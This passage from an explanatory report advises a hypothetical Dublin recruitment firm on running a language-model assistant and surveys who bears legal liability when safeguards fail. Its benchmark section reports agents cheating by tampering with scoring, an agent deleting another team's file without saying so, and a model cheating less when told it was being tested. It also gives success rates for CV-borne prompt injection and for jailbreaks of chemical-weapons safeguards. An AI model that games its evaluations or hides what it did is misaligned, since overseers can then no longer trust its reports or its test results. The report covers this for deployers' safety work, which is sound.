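The hosts' filters target harms common to all their customers, so the firm still has to guard against leaks of applicants' data and bad advice about jobs. Before launch, it should also check its developer's current usage policy for extra conditions on hiring. In version C, the firm has to switch on any safeguards itself.

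Two of the 2024 recommendations are cheap enough for a small firm to adopt anyway. One is to replace free text with menus where possible, so that applicants pick a vacancy from a list. The other is to add a button for reporting bad answers. In 2024, reports about Snapchat's chatbot went to Snapchat but not to OpenAI, whose model it used. The Dublin firm should pass serious reports on to its host, which can't otherwise see that a safeguard failed.

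### Choosing a model on safety evidence

Models differ far more in some kinds of safety than their similar marketing suggests. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and publishes results there on 17 benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up storage, deleted a file another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

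| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small gaps mean little with only 25 scenarios. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 4% and 60% is real, and it is a problem for version B because Gemini 3.8 Flash is the model that Google lets customers fine-tune.

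Cheating may still be the wrong benchmark for this firm, because its chat has almost no tools and its ranking program reads one application at a time. Hidden instructions in CVs are a more likely problem, and models rank differently on that test. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest, while attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A deployer should rely on the two or three benchmarks closest to its own use and ignore any overall impression of which company is "safe".

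The tracker also covers misuse. The chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards against helping with chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 against GPT-6.2 Astra would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. This is a good reason to count flags per user as well as judging each message, and to suspend accounts that collect many.

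Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested, which is a harder problem. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment on one task, in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% without the line and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative. If the effect is general, published scores for the newest models are best cases, and a deployer learns more from tests disguised as its normal work.

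### When the model changes

A new model version can be safer or less safe than the old one, as has happened with recent Claude models. The firm should therefore repeat its release tests, the same ones it would run after fine-tuning, whenever the model, the system prompt or a filter changes. If the host allows it, the firm should request a fixed version so that the model can't change without notice.

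Before switching models, the firm can run the new one in the background on real requests and compare the answers, without showing them to anyone. Anthropic tested its 2026 filters this way for a month. The firm can then use the new model for one vacancy and watch it closely. It should not switch models partway through a vacancy, because the two models' scores aren't comparable and later applicants would face a different standard.

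Someone at the firm should keep track of when each model will be retired. Three months is a sensible minimum for testing a replacement. A firm that starts in the last week will have to accept the new model however it behaves, because there will be no time to fix problems or choose another.

### Human review that finds something

Reading a random sample of the log is a good way to notice confusing answers, but it is almost useless for finding harmful requests that the filter missed. In the example with 100,000 requests, the filter leaves nearly 99,000 unflagged, and five of these are harmful. A reviewer who reads 200 unflagged requests a week would find a harmful one about every two years.

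Reviewers should spend most of their time on cases where problems are more likely, such as complaints, users with repeated flags, and messages that scored just under the threshold. A second model can also search the whole log. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in records of agents' work, and checked the monitor against examples that people had already identified. It treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases, and deployers should treat the rates in their own monitoring reports the same way.

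The firm should also check how well recruiters review the rankings. If recruiters changed none of the last 300 rankings, the assistant may be excellent, or nobody may be reading the applications. To find out, the firm could add ten fictional applications with deliberately wrong scores to the recruiters' lists each month and count how many the recruiters correct. If they correct only four, review isn't working, and they probably need more time per application or a shorter list. The firm should tell recruiters about these tests and remove the fictional applicants before anyone makes a decision.

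It also helps to have a recruiter judge some applications before seeing the score. Once people have seen that the assistant ranked someone 140th, they tend to find reasons to agree.

### When something goes wrong

Suppose the firm switches to a new model on a Friday. By Tuesday a recruiter has noticed that applicants who uploaded scanned CVs are getting very low scores. By then the assistant has scored 140 applications for three vacancies, and two of the people affected have received rejections. A workable plan has these steps:

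1. The recruiter who noticed can pause the ranking at once, without a manager's approval.
2. The technical lead saves the logs before changing anything, because a hasty fix can destroy the evidence.
3. The firm restores the last version that passed its tests.
4. It uses the log to list everyone the fault could have affected, and recruiters read those applications themselves.
5. It reopens the two rejections and tells the applicants why.
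6. Someone checks whether the firm must report the incident, and informs the host.
7. The firm adds scanned CVs to its release tests, and a person who didn't build the fix approves the restart.

The third step works only if the firm has saved the model version, system prompt, ranking criteria and filter settings together, because nobody has tested the old prompt on a new model. In version C, the firm can keep the old weights for as long as it likes. In versions A and B, the host may have shut the old model down, so the firm needs either a second model that has already passed the tests or recruiters who can rank by hand for a few days.

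Restoring the software doesn't undo the decisions people made with it, so the fourth and fifth steps will usually take the longest. The firm should hold a timed rehearsal of the plan twice a year, on a day when the technical lead is away.

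## Who is liable when safeguards fail, and does following a standard help?

When a safeguard fails and someone gets hurt, the deployer is usually the first to face a claim, because it ran the assistant the person was using. The developer may have to share the cost, which is more likely in the EU than in the United States. Following a recognised standard helps a deployer show that it took care, but it rarely blocks a claim.

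To get compensation, a person has to find a legal rule that covers their kind of loss and prove the facts that the rule requires. Two imaginary applicants to the Dublin firm have very different chances. Aoife, after several rejections, writes in the chat that she wants to harm herself. The original model would have directed her to a crisis line, but the fine-tuned copy in version B gives a harmful answer, and she is badly injured. Marek gets a low ranking because the assistant marks down foreign-sounding names, and no recruiter reads his application.

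### The EU's new product liability rules

Claims like Aoife's become much easier for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers pay for the harm a defective product causes, even if they were careful. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires.

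Older products stay under the old rules, but a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If the Dublin firm launched its assistant in October and retrained it in the spring, the new rules could cover the retrained version.

The new rules compensate people for:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
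- damage to property, unless its owner used it only for work
- destroyed or corrupted data, unless someone used the data for work.

Marek lost the chance of a job, which is not on the list, and the recitals exclude discrimination and pure economic loss as grounds for a claim by themselves. If the rejection led to diagnosed depression, he could try to claim for that, but he would have to show that an unfair ranking made the software unsafe and that it caused his illness. Equality law offers him a better route because once he establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the firm has to disprove it. But Irish law generally caps a job applicant's compensation at €13,000, with an exception for sex discrimination claims brought in the Circuit Court.

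Aoife's injury is on the list, but the firm could argue that the chat only gave her information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim by a newspaper reader whose skin reacted badly to a printed health tip, because wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Unlike that reader, Aoife can point to a fault in the software, which failed to recognise a crisis and respond safely. Her argument seems stronger, but no court has yet applied the new rules to a chatbot.

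### Who counts as the manufacturer

A company is a manufacturer if it develops a product, sells it under its own name, or develops it for its own use. The Dublin firm is therefore the manufacturer of its assistant even in version A. A company whose staff only use somebody else's finished tool is in a different position. For example, the blogger Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer.

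The language model is a component of the assistant, so its developer can also be liable if the model itself was defective. Aoife could then claim the full amount from either company. The developer has a defence if the fault came from the assistant's design or from the firm's instructions, and a training file closely resembles an instruction. The firm could reply that the host tested and released the tuned copy.

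A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
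2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk.

This test tracks safety better than the one-third computing test for models because it depends on whether the change made the product more dangerous. Suppose a shop buys a finished customer-service chatbot and fine-tunes it on old emails, and the chatbot starts answering harmful requests. If the vendor had not foreseen this, the shop could be liable as a manufacturer. If the vendor offered fine-tuning as a feature, the change probably stayed within the vendor's control, and the vendor remains liable for it.

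A company that modifies a product escapes liability if it proves that the damage came from a part its change did not affect. Tests from before and after fine-tuning are the obvious evidence, so a company that never tested the original model will struggle to use this defence.

In version C, the firm could be the only company a claimant can sue. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and under its recitals, a company that builds such software into a product is liable for the software's defects. It is unclear whether a large developer acts commercially when it gives weights away to attract customers to its paid services, but a claimant would have good reason to argue that it does.

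### How a court can presume a defect

Aoife still has to prove her injury, a defect and a link between them, but the new rules make the last two easier. Her claim might go like this:

1. She produces her medical records and the saved chat, which make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the firm to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs and safety tests. If the firm fails to do so, the court presumes that the assistant was defective.
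3. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned.
4. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was the likely cause of her injury. She does not have to explain how the model works.
5. The firm can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

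The disclosure rule could discourage testing, since a bad result may end up in court. But a firm that hasn't tested has little evidence to rebut a presumption. A firm is in the best position if it tests and fixes the problems it finds, and probably in the worst if it finds a problem and launches without fixing it.

One defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the firm knew. Researchers have reported since 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so this defence seems very unlikely to succeed for a firm that fine-tuned a model and did not retest it. The firm also cannot reduce what it owes by blaming an outsider who exploited a weakness, but a court may reduce the amount if the injured person was at fault.

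### How far member states have got

Member states must turn the Directive into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that by August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, twelve states had drafts, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known progress. Germany has since adopted its law and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

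Ireland was one of the seven early-stage states and had not published a draft. If it misses the deadline, Aoife generally cannot rely on the Directive against a private company. She would have to use existing Irish law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

National laws will differ, although the Directive mostly forbids stricter or looser rules. Finland, for example, will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Reed Smith also reports that Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding wording for when a claimant's difficulties trigger the presumptions.

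None of this helps Marek. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some for discrimination, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament. Parliament's centrist groups disagree about bringing such rules back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member who supports them, arguing that harm from AI should not be excused as innovation any more than an exploding phone charger would be.

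### Negligence in the United States

American claimants often rely on negligence, which requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. The California Legislature's *AB 316*, an analysis of a 2025 bill, repeats the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care.

Judges sometimes describe carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution that costs *B* is worth taking if it lowers the probability of a loss *L* by Δ*P* and

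$$B < \Delta P \times L$$

Suppose a safety test after fine-tuning costs $3,000, and a serious injury would cost $1 million. If testing lowers the chance of that injury by 1 in 200, it saves $5,000 on average, and skipping it looks careless. If it lowers the chance by only 1 in 500, it saves $2,000, less than the test costs. Nobody knows the probability for a recruitment assistant, so each side would hire an expert to argue about it. Courts seldom actually do this calculation, but it shows why skipping a cheap precaution is hard to justify.

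Some companies have argued that their AI acted on its own. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from escaping liability by asserting that it caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore applies this rule to employers whose AI tools discriminate against applicants in *AB 316 Defendant in a Civil Lawsuit Cannot Shift Liability to AI*.

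The ban leaves other defenses open. A claimant still has to prove every part of the case, and a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another company was more at fault. The unforeseeability argument is close to the banned argument that the model did it by itself. A deployer that fine-tuned its model will find it harder to claim that the harm was unforeseeable as evidence of safety drift accumulates.

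### Shared fault in Colorado

Colorado's new law on automated decisions covers lawsuits brought under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws when a covered tool leads to unlawful discrimination. The court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to their relative responsibility (Holland & Knight, 2026). The law does not make each of them liable for the whole amount.

Suppose an applicant in Denver wins $100,000, and the court puts 60% of the fault on the employer and 40% on a software vendor that has gone bankrupt. The applicant collects $60,000 from the employer. Under the EU's product liability rules, which don't cover discrimination, an injured person could collect the full award from the solvent company.

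According to the law firm Finnegan, a Colorado developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool for its intended purpose. That is fair to a vendor whose customer ignores clear limits, but it also lets the developer of a general-purpose model protect itself by excluding hiring from the permitted uses. Marek's counterpart in Colorado could then probably hold only the Dublin firm responsible for the ranking tool.

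### What courts have decided

The best-known case about a deployer's chatbot was a dispute with Air Canada involving about 800 Canadian dollars. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares for travel after a death in the family. It replied that he could book at full price and apply for the discount afterwards. Another page of the airline's website correctly stated that he could not apply afterwards, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

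In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told customers, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt, the customer, had no reason to check one page of it against another.

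The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot may not have been a language model. But the reasoning is sound and applies to the Dublin firm. If the firm's assistant gives an applicant the wrong closing date, a correct date elsewhere on the site is unlikely to excuse the firm. Moffatt's loss was purely financial, so the EU's product liability rules would not have helped him.

*Mobley v. Workday* is closer to Marek's problem. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used Workday's software, and claims that it screened him out because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let the age claims go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decides whether the software discriminated, but they show that a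 company can face a discrimination claim without being the employer. The Dublin firm is more exposed than Workday, because US employment discrimination law already covers employment agencies.

Courts have said less about physical harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also let the mother pursue Google as a component supplier, which is how plaintiffs can reach an upstream developer under American law. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on these questions.

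In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and other families have brought similar suits. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that Raine misused the product. Judgments in these cases could settle whether a chatbot is legally a product, and whether a safeguard that works most of the time is good enough. OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A deployer that ignores a public warning like this would find it hard to argue later that the failure was unforeseeable.

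### Bills in Congress

Two bills in Congress would push liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over unsafe design or missing warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill's effect on deployers would therefore depend largely on whether ordinary fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification.

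Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. The professionals would remain responsible for their own mistakes.

Neither bill is law. Both lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

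### How contracts pass the risk on

Developers' standard contracts leave most of the risk with deployers. In their 2025 business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic both limited their liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Both companies offered to defend customers against copyright and similar claims, but this is irrelevant to Aoife and Marek. Customers had to cover certain claims that arose from their own applications or from breaches of the rules.

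Suppose a court awards Aoife €200,000, and the Dublin firm has paid €6,000 for the model that year. Even if the developer was mostly at fault, a cap of this kind would let the firm recover only €6,000, or 3% of the award. In versions A and B, the firm may have a contract only with the cloud company, whose terms could differ.

Deployers also pass losses on to their own customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses its AI agent causes. The EU's new rules would not prevent this because they do not cover lost money.

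They do stop a company from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, so a line in the chat's terms of use that excludes liability for injury would not work against Aoife. Companies have more freedom in contracts with each other. A small software maker may get its customer to agree not to reclaim compensation from it, so the Dublin firm should look for such a clause before it buys a filter from a start-up.

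Colorado goes further on discrimination by voiding contract terms that make one party cover liability for another's own discrimination, according to a clause quoted in Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law*. A vendor can't make an employer pay for the vendor's share of liability, but a cap on damages is a different kind of term and may still be enforceable.

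### What following a standard is worth

The most widely used American standard for how organisations should manage AI risks is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023. It is voluntary and groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A 2024 supplement, the generative AI profile, suggests actions for systems such as language models. Two of them are to reassess a model's risks after fine-tuning and to verify that fine-tuning hasn't compromised its safety controls. These are probably the profile's most useful suggestions for a deployer in version B.

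An outside auditor can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The certificate covers how the company manages AI but does not show that a particular model refuses harmful requests, so a certified company could still run a model that no longer refuses most of them.

The legal value of a standard depends on which law a claim or investigation relies on.

| Legal effect | Where it applies | What a deployer gains |
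|---|---|---|
| Presumption that a system meets the rules | EU AI Act, for harmonised standards | The authorities start from the position that the system complies |
| Statutory defence | Texas | Protection from the attorney general, under certain conditions |
| Evidence of care | Negligence claims | A better chance of persuading the court |
| One factor among many | EU product liability | Some help in showing that the product was safe |

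The presumption is the strongest of these, but nobody can use it yet. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published a reference to that standard in its Official Journal. European standards bodies are still writing the harmonised standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of those standards. The presumption will apply only to a provider's requirements for the system, so it would help the Dublin firm as the assistant's provider but would not show that recruiters supervise the rankings properly.

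The Texas Act gives a company a defence against liability if it discovers a violation itself, for example through feedback or adversarial testing. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar recognised framework. Following a framework is therefore not enough unless the company also finds the violation. This rule is well designed because it rewards companies for looking for failures. But only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so the defence does not protect a company when an injured person sues for negligence.

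Colorado used to offer more protection under its 2024 AI Act, which has been repealed. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that companies had to complete impact assessments to be protected from enforcement. The law firm Krieg DeVault notes that deployers' risk programmes had to align with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something comparable. A company that built such a programme for Colorado no longer gets that protection, but it still has the evidence the programme produced.

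Evidence of precautions can help a developer win a case. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued over an accusation that ChatGPT had made up about him. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, one of which was that he had not shown any lack of care, while OpenAI had produced evidence of its efforts to reduce errors and warn users. But following common practice does not guarantee protection from liability. In 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry did not carry them either. Similarly, a jury may find a certified developer liable if an inexpensive test would have caught the fault.

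Standards help least under the EU's product liability rules, because a careful manufacturer is still liable if its product was defective. Breaking a mandatory safety requirement can create a presumption that the product was defective, but a manufacturer that meets every requirement gets no presumption of safety. Compliance is a defence only when a legal requirement itself caused the defect, which will be very rare for a chatbot.

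Businesses want more statutory defences, and they have a reasonable case. A small firm can't predict what a court will consider careful in five years, and a clear defence would give it a reason to pay for testing now. But the firm might spend the money on documents instead. NIST's framework sets no minimum refusal rate, so a firm could follow it diligently and still launch an unsafe model. A defence would do more good if it required the firm to retest after every change and act on the results.

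### Who should carry the duty?

The argument for placing most of the liability on developers is that they control the safeguards, know the limits best, and can fix failures most cheaply.

The first is mostly true in version A, partly true in version B, where the firm chose the training data, and false in version C, where the firm holds the weights. In all three versions, the firm controls the safeguards outside the model, such as human review.

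Developers know more about their models' general weaknesses, since they run far more tests than any customer could. But they don't know that distressed applicants will use one firm's model late at night, or that the firm's past hiring decisions were unfair. The law can also change what each side knows. If developers had to publish how well refusals survive fine-tuning, deployers would know much more, and it would be fairer to hold deployers responsible.

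The premise about cost matters most, because liability does the most good when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose 10,000 deployers use a model that responds poorly to self-harm messages. The developer could fix the model for €2 million, or €200 per deployer. If each deployer had to build its own filter for €3,000, the total would be €30 million. But the deploying firm can prevent harms like Marek's at a lower cost than the developer. The firm can compare a few hundred pairs of applications for the jobs it fills, while the developer would have to test its model on thousands of occupations and hiring criteria.

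Deployers' defenders add that a small firm can't inspect a model or negotiate a contract, and may go bankrupt before it pays compensation. Developers reply that they can't supervise millions of uses, and that liability for every customer's mistake would make them withdraw useful features or stop releasing open weights. Both points are true, but each supports a narrower rule than its supporters usually want. The limits on small deployers are a reason to let injured people seek compensation from the developer too, but they don't excuse a firm that never tested its own changes. Developers can reasonably cite their inability to supervise every use when the harm is an unfair ranking, but that is a poor excuse when a filter has stopped working for everybody.

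Who the law makes liable by default matters a great deal when one company can't negotiate. A recruitment firm that has to accept a developer's standard terms, for example, can't push the cost back to the developer. Some economists would say that the default matters less than it seems, because companies can shift the cost between themselves by contract, but that works only when both sides can bargain.

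It makes more sense to assign the duty by type of failure than to choose one company for everything.

| Failure | Who controls the safeguard | Who knows its limits | Who can fix it most cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A host's filter stops working | Host or developer | Host or developer | Host or developer |
| The original model handles a crisis badly | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Refusals weaken after hosted fine-tuning (B) | Shared | Developer in general, deployer for its own data | Host, by testing every tuned copy |
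| Refusals weaken after the deployer trains the weights (C) | Deployer | Deployer, if it tests | Deployer |
| The ranking is unfair | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| The chat reveals another applicant's file | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

The injured person shouldn't have to work out which row applies. Aoife can't know whether the developer's training or the firm's fine-tuning caused the answer she received. Under the EU's approach she doesn't need to, because she can claim the full amount from one liable company and leave it to recover a share from the other. That recovery is the weak point, because as long as a developer can cap its share at a year's fees, the deployer will pay for many failures that only the developer could have prevented.
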